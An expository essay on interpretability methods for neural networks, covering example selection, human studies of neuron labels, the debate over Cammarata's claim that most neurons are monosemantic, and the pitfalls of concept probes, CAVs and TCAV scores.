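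The proposed list covers only what somebody has tested. When engineers say that a system understands junctions, they usually also mean that it will cope with arrangements of cyclists and cars it has never encountered. That prediction can turn out false. Evidence about mechanisms matters most here, because past successes could have come from a shortcut, whereas knowing the rule the system follows gives a reason to expect success outside the tested cases.

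## What people learn from similar examples

To work out which rule a network follows, people usually start with a row of examples that make one unit or direction respond. They quickly see what the examples have in common, but the network may be responding to something else, depending on how the software chose the examples and what it left out.

### Three ways to choose the examples

The simplest method is to run a large collection of pictures through the network, sort them by the activation of one unit and show the top few. Researchers also make artificial examples by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels to maximize the unit's activation.

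A unit can have a high activation for a picture but contribute little to the network's answer. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, therefore choose examples by relevance, meaning the unit's contribution to a particular prediction. They build on an older method that takes the score for the predicted class and divides it among the units of each layer, working backwards. In its simplest form, if a unit has a relevance of 6 and received inputs of 2 and 1 from two earlier units, the first gets a relevance of 4 and the second gets 2.

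Continuing this down to the pixels produces an ordinary heatmap, which combines the contributions of all concepts. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) keeps only the paths through a chosen unit, so each unit gets its own heatmap. Achtibat and colleagues show why this helps, using a network that estimates people's ages. For the faces of a child, a young adult and a person over 60, the ordinary heatmap highlights the region around the eyes. The examples suggest that the network detected large irides in the child, visible eyebrows and more of the white of the eye in the young adult, and wrinkles in the oldest person.

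The examples come from a second method, Relevance Maximization (RelMax), which sorts pictures by the unit's relevance to a class instead of its activation. In a simplified calculation, relevance is the unit's activation multiplied by how strongly the later layers pass it on to the class "dog", which varies between pictures because it depends on which other units are active. If a close-up of a fur rug activates a "fur" unit at 9 but the later layers pass on only 0.1 of this to "dog", the unit's relevance is 0.9. If a photograph of a terrier activates the unit at 4 and the later layers pass on 0.5, its relevance is 2. Sorting by relevance therefore puts the terrier ahead of the rug, even though the rug activates the unit more.

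One unit can therefore have several rows of examples, one for each class it contributes to. The row for "dog" is useful for learning what the unit does in decisions about dogs. It can also mislead, because it will mostly show dogs, so a general fur detector may look like a dog detector.

In one of the paper's examples, a network identifies a bird as a northern flicker. An ordinary heatmap highlights the head, as it does for almost any bird. CRP splits the decision among units that Achtibat and colleagues call "dots", "red spot", "black eyes" and "elongated dots and stripes", and the dotted texture contributes most. The "red spot" unit also contributes at the tail, where the bird has a red stripe in its feathers. As with CRAFT, the names come from the researchers' interpretation of the examples.

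A prototype network uses its examples in the calculation itself. In ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019), training produces a set of vectors and then replaces each one with the activation vector of the nearest patch from a training picture of the right class. Each prototype therefore has a real patch to go with it. For a new picture, the network finds the patch whose activation vector is closest to the prototype, takes the squared distance *d*² and computes

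similarity = log((*d*² + 1) ÷ (*d*² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a squared distance of 4 gives about 0.2. The score for each class is a weighted sum of these similarities. The user sees the two patches side by side, as if to say that the network chose this species because this wing looks like that wing. The comparison really does determine the answer, which is more than one can say for a row of top activations. But the network measures distance between activation vectors, and the user compares pictures.

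### How well people read the examples

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) tested whether examples help people predict how a unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, will respond. Participants saw reference images for a unit, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. With artificial reference images they were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With real photographs, intended as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time and were also faster and more confident. With only one reference image instead of a set, accuracy was 65% for artificial images and 73% for photographs.

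So people learn something from real examples, and more than from the artificial images that researchers designed for the purpose. But the task is easier than it sounds, because one of the two photographs activates the unit strongly and the other hardly at all. A participant can often succeed by picking the one that looks more like the references, without having any particular concept in mind. Participants in the ACE study did very well at a similar matching task but often disagreed about what to call the groups.

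Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave people the same kind of task for 767 units from nine vision models of different sizes and designs. Neither a larger model nor a larger training set made the units easier to interpret. The units of newer models were no easier to interpret than those of InceptionV1, by then almost a decade old, and those of the most recent models seemed harder.

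Predicting a unit's response is also different from judging a decision. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) asked nearly 1,000 people to use explanations from four methods, two of which rely on prototypes. The explanations made people more inclined to trust the model, even when its prediction was wrong, and did not differ enough between right and wrong predictions for people to tell them apart. Participants also rated how similar the paired patches looked, and their ratings often disagreed with the network's. This is a serious problem for prototypes, because the explanation "this looks like that" has little value to a user who can't see the resemblance, and may have even less if the user accepts it without question.

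Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) show in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that the mismatch can be severe. They added carefully computed noise to pictures, too faint for a person to notice, and ProtoPNet then matched prototypes to patches that looked nothing like them. Their second experiment is more worrying because it used JPEG compression, which almost every camera and website applies, while deliberate noise of this kind may be rare in practice. Compression changed the similarity scores in ways unrelated to the visible content. People who build prototype systems can still use an unusually low similarity to flag an odd input, but they need to test the flag separately.

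Achtibat and colleagues also ran a user study, and report that CRP and RelMax had advantages over several kinds of heatmap. Because the comparison was with heatmaps, the study supports showing people concepts and examples in addition to locations. It is weaker evidence on whether relevance selects better examples than activation does. Heatmaps are also a weak baseline, since the workers in the study with the captioned pictures did hardly better than chance.

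### Why the top examples don't settle the concept

Any small set of pictures has many properties in common. If a unit's top examples are all red fire engines, the unit might respond to fire engines, large vehicles, ladders or the color red. More pictures of red fire engines won't show which, but pictures with only some of these properties, such as a red apple or a green fire engine, can help.

The collection that the software searches matters just as much. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the sentences that most activated individual BERT neurons in several text collections. A neuron's top sentences in one collection often shared a pattern that a reader would have confidently named, but its top sentences in another collection shared a different pattern. The same happened with directions that combine several neurons. This is partly because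 each collection covers only a narrow slice of English, and partly because sentences from different collections tend to lie in different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences farthest along a given direction have different content in each collection.

Suppose a neuron reaches an activation of 5 on song lyrics and 4 on contract clauses. In a collection of legal documents, all ten top examples will be contract clauses. In a collection of web pages with thousands of lyrics and contracts, all ten will be lyrics, because every lyric ranks above every clause. Adding more text won't show that the neuron responds to both as long as the analyst only looks at the top examples.

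Sampling at random from all the strong activations is better, but a small sample can still miss rare cases. If 5% of a neuron's strong activations are unrelated to the main pattern, a random sample of twelve has about a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of including none of them. A label that describes only the main pattern would then fit every example in the sample, even though it is wrong for 5% of the neuron's strong activations.

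Examples selected by input can also hide what a neuron contributes to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both in text about a password-cracking tool and in text about the Gospels. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely: the tool is called John the Ripper, and John is the traditional author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name, and without it the pair looks arbitrary. Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure does not cover cases where a neuron contributes one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another.

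A row of examples can therefore lead people to underestimate or overestimate the number of concepts involved. The most discussed neuron in this field may represent one concept, even though its examples suggest several.

### The cat-and-car neuron

*Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others, illustrates polysemantic neurons with neuron 55 in 4e, a late layer of InceptionV1. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the paper's description of "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", which have no obvious feature in common.

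Most researchers came to accept superposition as the explanation. This is the hypothesis behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that concepts outnumber neurons and have to share them. On this view, a neuron's meanings are more or less arbitrary, so knowing one doesn't help predict the others. *Zoom In* was part of an attempt to trace how InceptionV1 works neuron by neuron. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a significant barrier to that project and applies SAEs to the early layers to address it.

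On 15 October 2026, Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that rejects this explanation, including his own part in it. He now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. He argues that the field misread its standard examples and that most neurons have a function people can understand. In a passage quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, he describes opening the familiar grid of cats and cars and asking, for the first time, what one thing it might show. He saw a V shape almost at once. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle has a similar outline.

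If he is right, the neuron should respond to V shapes unrelated to cats or cars. Press reports of the essay give several examples. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* mentions fox faces and V-shaped flames, and Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes lower the neuron's activation. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

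Cammarata also says that InceptionV1 contains more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If so, the cat-and-car neuron is not an isolated case. When a neuron puzzles him, he reminds himself to try describing it without groups of nouns. "Cats and cars" names two kinds of object, but the network may have grouped the pictures by a property that doesn't depend on the kind of object.

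He revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics, the revision clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature underlying both. This is a weaker claim than saying it detects only V shapes, and the difference matters for predicting what the neuron will do. A neuron that responds to any V should respond as strongly to a folded napkin as to a cat with the same outline. If it responds more to the cat, "V shape" is an incomplete description of what it detects. The cat legs would also still need an explanation.

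The essay reinterprets a second example from *Zoom In*, a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons. At the time, Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

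He proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to new patterns during training, each related to the one before. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call this neuron polysemantic. In another model, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some long strings of random-looking characters and some Bengali text. When he decoded the strings, he found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led him back to "pr".

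These cases are persuasive individually, but Cammarata found the link in each by looking for one. With enough effort, people could probably find something in common between most pairs of things. The letters "pr" and the V shape are convincing links to the extent that they are specific enough for the next example to prove them wrong.

### Counting the neurons with one job

The essay's best-known numbers are for Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. Cammarata counts "poles" instead of neurons, because a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative and the two ends may do different things. In preliminary audits, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

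He acknowledges that these figures depend on judgement. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines. Whether it counts as having one function or several depends on how weak an activation he includes and how broadly he defines a function. His tools also sometimes made a neuron look less coherent than it was. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it read only the preceding text. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered strong activations, but these samples were small.

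Many readers compared the 90% with an earlier figure of 1.7%, from a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata had started. In it, the language model GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each neuron in the older model GPT-2. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half the variance in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. To meet that standard, an explanation has to predict how active the neuron will be across many inputs. Saying that a neuron has "one main job" is a judgement about what its stronger activations have in common, so a neuron can easily meet one standard and fail the other. Mowshowitz, who considers the essay important, also says that the two figures are not directly comparable.

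A comparison on the same model is more informative. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, the version with 307,200 neurons, and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference between 1.7% and 70%. Better tools and a more lenient standard each explain some of it, but we can't work out how much from the two figures alone.

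Cammarata says that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but that later improvements to the network's architecture raise the share to 99–100% with the same model size and training data. This fits Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's finding that scale alone doesn't make vision models easier to interpret. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them readable at every size, with one neuron for cars in general in the small ones and many neurons for particular cars in the large ones. But he also expects larger models to be easier to read because each neuron responds to a narrower range of things, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's experiments on people found no such benefit in vision models. "Easy to interpret" was Cammarata's own judgement, after thousands of hours with these networks. Repeating the matching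 task on his retrained models would show whether other people find them as easy.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks its definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This objection is hard to settle by argument, because both sides can look at the same row of examples and disagree about how many meanings it shows.

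Nanda also worries that even when researchers understand some of what a neuron does, it may be very hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times illustrates this with a deliberately silly example, in which a neuron for pointed objects combines with a neuron for socks to form part of a plan to take over the world. The concern is real because safety depends on rare cases, and a row of top examples shows typical ones. A related objection in the press coverage is that even a correct label for every neuron wouldn't explain how the neurons work together. Cammarata replies to such concerns that each explained neuron constrains the explanation of its neighbours, as in a crossword. He also suggests that studying a network's own neurons and circuits might be most of what the field needs, though he calls this highly speculative.

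### Testing a label on new cases

Arguments about whether a neuron has one meaning or two tend to go in circles. It is more productive to ask what a proposed label predicts. If "V shape" is a better label than "cats and cars", it should do better on pictures that nobody used to think of it. Here are the reported cases for neuron 55:

| Picture | Prediction from "cats and cars" | Prediction from "V shape" | Reported response |
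|---|---|---|---|
| Fox's face | none | active | active |
| Corner of a pool table | none | active | active |
| Nose of a bullet train | none | active | active |
| V-shaped flame | none | active | active |
| Snail's shell | none | none | none |
| Dobermann's face | none | arguable | none |

The first four rows support the V-shape label. The neuron doesn't respond to the snail's shell, which rules out the idea that it responds to everything, but both labels predict this, so the shell doesn't help to choose between them. A dobermann has a narrow muzzle and often pointed ears, so a person who knew only the V-shape label might well expect a response. Anyone who sees the result first can decide that a dobermann's face isn't really V-shaped, so the prediction only counts if somebody writes it down beforehand.

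The table has no cat or car without a V. A good test would be a cat curled up with its face hidden or a car seen exactly from the side. The label "V shape" implies that the neuron would not respond to these images, while "cats and cars" implies a strong response. Since the revised essay says that the neuron does detect cats and cars, the response may well be somewhere in between, and measuring its strength would describe the neuron better than either label.

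Silent cases are easy to neglect because a row of top examples doesn't contain any, and there are so many that it isn't obvious which to check. The useful ones are near misses, which resemble the examples in most respects but lack the property in the label. If an analyst tests 60 near misses and the neuron stays silent on all of them, it could still respond to about 5% of near misses in general, because a neuron with that rate would stay silent on all 60 with probability 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05.

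Cammarata's colleagues have since tested labels by prediction on a large scale. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (10 November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second language model then used each description to judge whether the neuron would respond to a given passage. When tested against random text, it was right 95% of the time.

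That is a good result, but random text is an easy comparison. A description such as "text about Colorado" will separate Colorado passages from random ones even if the neuron responds to the Rocky Mountains in general. The figure also doesn't show how well the description would work on ordinary text, where most neurons are inactive most of the time. Suppose a neuron responds to one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. In a million passages, the judge would correctly pick out 950 of the 1,000 that activate the neuron and wrongly pick out 49,950 of the rest, so fewer than 2% of its positive predictions would be right.

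Tigges and colleagues also ran harder tests. In one, they switched a neuron off, which made the model worse at predicting text, and then replaced the neuron's activations with values that the judge had estimated from the description. The judge had to estimate the neuron's activity word by word, including where it should become inactive again within a passage. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, this recovered 73% of the loss that such a replacement could recover. In another test, agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This shows that a description identifies something that strongly activates the neuron, though it could still be too broad.

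Tigges and colleagues also partly answer the worry about weak activations. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers, its loss rose by only 2.9%. They argue that most of what neurons contribute comes from their strongest responses, which are the ones that examples display. But an average over all text can hide a large effect on a small part of it, and Nanda's objection concerns the rare parts. The paper includes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

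Nobody had to make predictions of this kind for the 2020 description of neuron 55, and the description lasted six years. Cammarata says he needed about five seconds to find a better one.

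## How reliably a concept can be read from a model's activations

Cammarata could look for a better description of neuron 55 because the neuron had no name to begin with. With a probe, the analyst starts with a named concept, such as "car", and looks for a direction that matches it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) observe that researchers often scrutinise directions found without labels, because someone has to interpret them, but rarely question directions found from labelled examples. Such a direction may represent something other than the concept used to label the examples.

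### Changing the collection of examples

A probe needs pictures in which people have labelled the concepts, and few large collections of these exist. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested how much the choice of collection matters. They took one network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice, each time with a different part of Broden, the labelled data set from *Network Dissection*. The two parts were ADE20k, which has 19,733 pictures, and Pascal, which has 10,103.

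One simple method fits a formula that predicts the network's answer from a weighted list of the concepts in the picture. With the ADE20k dataset, the top concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink. With the Pascal dataset, they were plaything and road. For "corn field", the concepts were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, but included tire, dog and signboard with Pascal. The network was the same each time, so these differences come entirely from the choice of dataset.

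More elaborate methods had the same problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 units by the overlap method of *Network Dissection*, and the two collections gave very different labels for 60 of them. Unit 239, for example, was labelled a pool-table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal. The label from one collection usually scored below the threshold of 0.04 in the other, which suggests that most of these units were not polysemantic units that detected both concepts.

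Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained concept activation vectors (CAVs) for 32 concepts on each of two picture collections, ADE20k and Pascal. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was about 0.08, even though the probes separated the concepts well in both collections. They suspect that the similarity is low because the collections differ in make-up. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. They recommend using a collection that resembles the network's training data, but acknowledge that this is hard because few collections are available.

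The study also questions whether the concepts are suitable explanations. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests that the network detects the objects first and infers the room from them. If so, the objects should be easier to learn than the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues scored concepts and scene classes by average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with the concept or class above those without it, and adjusted the scores for how common each one is. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. Bathroom scored 43.3%, toilet 39.9% and bathtub 11.1%. The gap was wider for bird pictures, with 2.3% for concepts such as wing colour and 65.9% for species.

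The comparison favours the classes, though, because the whole scene network was trained on them, whereas each concept got only a linear probe on the finished network's activations. A network might also miss many toilets but still detect them well enough to help it recognise bathrooms. The numbers make the "objects first" story doubtful but don't rule it out.

Concept-based explanations are also limited by how well people can recognise and use the concepts. In the same study, 125 online workers looked at pictures, ticked the concepts they could see and guessed which of four classes the network had chosen. With 8 concepts to check, they recognised 72% of those present and took about 17 seconds per picture. With 32, they recognised 57% and took 46 seconds. They guessed the network's choice correctly roughly 64% of the time regardless of the number of concepts, barely better than the 60% for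 a group that saw only example pictures.

When the workers had to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% preferred an explanation with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. The paper's upper limit of 32 is based mostly on this preference, since nobody had to work with a longer list. An engineer looking for a fault might accept a longer list, but some methods use over a thousand concepts.

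### Layers, entangled concepts and position

Even with a well-chosen collection, a CAV can mislead in ways that the probe's accuracy doesn't reveal. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Explaining Explainability*, using ImageNet and a set of artificial pictures of coloured and textured shapes called Elements. In Elements, the researchers choose which combinations of shape, colour and texture define a class, so they know which concepts an accurate network needs.

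CAVs for the same concept in different layers may not mean the same thing. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if adding one to the earlier layer has the same effect as adding the other to the later layer, for every input. This is often impossible. Suppose the step between the layers replaces negative values with zero, and the earlier layer's CAV adds 2 to one neuron. The next layer's value rises from 3 to 5 if the neuron's value was 3, but stays at 0 if it was −5. No single vector added to the next layer can produce both results.

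Concept activation vectors (CAVs) for "striped" in neighbouring layers of an ImageNet network were more consistent than random directions but still differed. TCAV scores, which measure how often moving the activations slightly along the CAV raises a class score, can therefore conflict between layers. For the class "solid red squares" in the Elements dataset, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although probes detected shapes with more than 93% accuracy in every layer. An analyst who tested only the first layer would conclude that crosses make the network more likely to predict "solid red squares".

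CAVs can also be entangled, meaning that one direction responds to several concepts. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements in which every red shape was a triangle, though triangles could have other colours. "Red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", even though that class depends only on stripes and shape. When the training data did not link red to triangles, "red" did not receive a high score for this class.

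Nicolson and colleagues think the network was not using red, because it classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly. This shows that the network doesn't need red to recognise a triangle, but red could still count as extra evidence for one. That would cause no mistakes as long as every red shape is a triangle. Pictures of red striped squares would be a better test. Either way, an analyst can't tell from a high score for "red" whether the colour itself matters or only the shape that usually comes with it.

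Concepts that exclude each other can also be entangled. A shape in Elements has only one colour, and the CAV for "red" often pointed partly away from the CAVs for "blue" and "green". It therefore represented "red, and not blue or green" rather than just "red".

The third property is that a CAV can depend on where the concept appears in the picture. In a convolutional network, a CAV usually has a separate weight for each unit at each place in the picture. If all the example pictures have stripes on the left, the CAV will represent "stripes on the left". In a network trained to recognise striped triangles on the left, a CAV from such examples had a high TCAV score, while a CAV for stripes on the right often scored no differently from random directions. Someone who had collected only pictures with stripes on the right might conclude that stripes don't matter to this class.

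One can check whether a CAV depends on position by mapping the length of its weight vector at each position. Such dependence is sometimes desirable. Nicolson and colleagues discuss a system for diagnosing skin cancer, where a CAV for dark corners of the photograph should depend on position but a CAV for a ruler beside the lesion should not. They also advise computing CAVs in several layers and checking whether related concepts have the expected relation.

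### What an accurate probe may have detected

Cars usually appear on roads, so a probe for roads will do quite well at finding pictures of cars. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues studied how much of a typical probe's accuracy comes from things that often appear with the concept. They used a common image network, 148 kinds of object from the Broden dataset, and balanced sets of pictures, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

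1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with the object, say a horse, and 50 without.
2. Run the probe on more pictures without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Train a second probe to separate these 50 mistakes from the ordinary pictures without horses. No picture in its training set is labelled as containing a horse.
4. Test both probes on new pictures with and without horses.

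The ordinary probes averaged 81%, and the probes trained on mistakes averaged 74%. The two directions for a concept had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often share a room, had a similarity of 0.44.

The result shows that a probe can be fairly accurate without having been trained on the concept it is supposed to detect. It doesn't show that most of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from the background, because the mistakes used to train the second probe may include animals that look like horses. A direction for "horse-like animal" is much closer to the intended concept than a direction for "pasture", but Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues count both as spurious because they apply the term to any cue that predicts the concept without being necessary for it.

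A second experiment isolates the background. The researchers cut the objects out of the test pictures, put them on random backgrounds and measured accuracy again. They also calculated what share of the positive evidence for each probe's answer came from the region the object occupied. Here are the results for some of the probes:

| Probe | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy with new backgrounds | Evidence from the object's region |
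|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Standard, same weights at every position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Trained on object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Trained on outlines, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Average of standard and outline directions, same weights at every position | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

With new backgrounds, the standard probe is hardly better than guessing. Part of this drop may come from the pasted pictures looking unnatural, which could disturb the network in other ways. But the outline probe was tested on the same pictures and lost only about four points, so the background probably explains much of the standard probe's drop.

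Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained the outline probes to mark where the object is, as well as to detect whether there is one. These probes need outlines drawn by people, and they respond more to textures such as shiny metal than to the parts that distinguish a car from other metal things. Using the same weights at every position requires nothing extra and helped nearly everywhere, probably because it gives the probe fewer ways to fit chance features of the training pictures. The averaged direction keeps the high ordinary accuracy and does slightly better on new backgrounds. More training pictures also helped the standard probes. Still, the best figure in the third column is 60.7%, which is low for everyday objects like cars and dogs.

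These probes do partly capture their concepts. Shifting activations slightly along the direction for "dog" raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, and those of other classes mostly near 50% of the time. In several late layers, however, the effect on dog breeds disappeared. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to directions that fail to capture the concept, and warn against the common practice of choosing whichever layer gives the most accurate probe.

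Example pictures did little to reveal these problems, because the highest-scoring pictures for a car probe contain cars whatever else the probe responds to. Heatmaps of the probe's output were more informative. For "building", they often highlighted the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor photograph.

### Repeatable scores can still be wrong

A different source of error is chance. Another random set of example pictures gives a slightly different CAV, and Schnoor and colleagues work out what this does to the TCAV score. For a single picture, let μ be the true sensitivity of the class to the concept. An estimate from N examples varies around μ with a standard deviation of σ/√N, where σ measures how noisy the examples are. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that the estimate is positive is

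Φ(√N × μ/σ),

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*. Take a weak positive influence with μ/σ = 0.1. With 100 examples, the sign comes out positive with probability Φ(1) ≈ 0.84, and with 400 examples with probability Φ(2) ≈ 0.98. For a neutral concept, μ is 0 and the probability is 0.5 however large N is, which is why more examples don't steady the score.

The usual remedy is to split the examples into batches, train a CAV on each and average the scores, but each CAV is then trained on less data. Splitting the 400 examples into four batches of 100 lowers the expected score from 0.98 back to 0.84, which is closer to neutral than the evidence warrants. Schnoor and colleagues show that their smooth score, computed from one CAV trained on all the examples, can reproduce the batch method's average with no more variation. With another setting, the same curve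 gives the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and assuming no prior knowledge.

Their tests on bird photographs show that this helps little if the direction is wrong to begin with. They built reference directions for attributes in two ways, either comparing all pictures with the attribute to all pictures without it, or making the comparison within each species and averaging the results. The two methods could give considerably different answers, because an attribute is more common in some species than in others and the pooled direction partly picks up the species. As the number of examples grew, the scores varied less from run to run, but some of the smooth scores moved slightly further from the reference balanced by species. Smoothing also left the ranking of concepts almost unchanged. It is a sound way to reduce noise, but it makes a biased probe's results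 more consistent without correcting the bias.

### Looking in the wrong part of the picture

These difficulties can still arise in a concept bottleneck model, which has a slot for each named concept but uses a neural network to predict the concepts. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) examined whether such models predict a concept from the region of the picture where it lies, a property they call locality.

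Raman and colleagues measure how a model's value for a concept changes when they mask the part of an image that shows it, and when they mask something else. In a photograph of an apple beside a bowl, masking the apple should change the value for "apple", but masking the bowl should not. They also compare images that agree on one concept and differ in others, to see how far the predicted value for the shared concept moves when it should stay the same. In their strictest test, they search for the largest change in the predicted value that any alteration outside the concept's region can produce.

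Many of the models failed to respect locality, some even on artificial pictures of triangles and squares that offered no shortcut. Raman and colleagues attribute this to concept predictors that don't clearly separate one concept from another. Failing the most severe test may be weak evidence about ordinary use, because carefully chosen changes can disrupt the outputs of many networks. Masking is closer to what a user would worry about. If the value for "red fruit" depends on the bowl, it can be right in nearly every photograph and still mislead users about how the model reached its answer.

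In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to photographs of the retina, using lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc as concepts. They obtained each concept from two models, one that outlines structures in medical images and one that answers questions about images in words. They divided each photograph into small regions, hid various combinations of them and recorded how much each concept's score changed. They then trained a separate model to predict these changes from which regions were hidden, which shows the regions each concept's score depends on.

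Neither source was better in every respect. The outlining model located the concepts more accurately, but for vessels, the question-answering model's score depended more closely on how much of the relevant evidence was hidden. The question-answering model was also more stable under some irrelevant additions to the picture, such as a date or a logo. A single reliability figure for a whole explanation would hide this variation. The audit uses only outputs, so it shows whether a concept score follows the visible evidence but not how the model encodes the concept. Its best-known figure, an R² of 0.85 for the outlining model, means that the separate model predicted the changes in the scores well, but predictable scores can still be wrong.

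Explanations can go wrong through bad luck or bad data, and, as Mollapour and colleagues note, people can also make them misleading on purpose.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

A probe's accuracy is informative only when compared with the accuracy expected if the network had learned nothing relevant. For a yes-or-no concept, this baseline is usually higher than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, because the probe is also trained and may learn part of the task itself.

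John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe reads parts of speech from a language model's activations. For the control task, one gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps it fixed, so that "cat" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 7. The language model can't have learned these tags, because they did not exist when it was trained. A probe that gets them right in new sentences must have recognised each word and memorised its tag. Hewitt and Liang define

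selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe might score 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random tags, while a simpler one scores 96% and 70%. The first is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is only 5 points, against 26 for the second. Its high accuracy is weaker evidence of what the language model represents, because it does nearly as well on meaningless tags. Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern when they compared small neural network probes with linear ones. They also found that the more accurate layer of a language model was not the more selective one, which is another reason not to choose a layer by accuracy alone.

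Control tasks detect memorisation, but not a car probe that responds to roads. Roads do predict cars, so the probe can use them without memorising anything. Detecting this requires tests such as changing the background.

Another baseline is an untrained network with random weights. It has learned nothing about language or images, but its activations still carry information about its input. Suppose a layer with randomly chosen weights receives two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and computes *a*₁ = 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ and *a*₂ = *x*₁ + *x*₂. A linear probe can recover *x*₁ exactly, because *a*₁ − *a*₂ = *x*₁. If *x*₁ encodes whether the input contains a certain word, the probe will detect that word perfectly, even though training contributed nothing. If a probe scores 85% on a trained network and 80% on an untrained one of the same design, only the 5-point difference is evidence that training made the concept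 easier to read.

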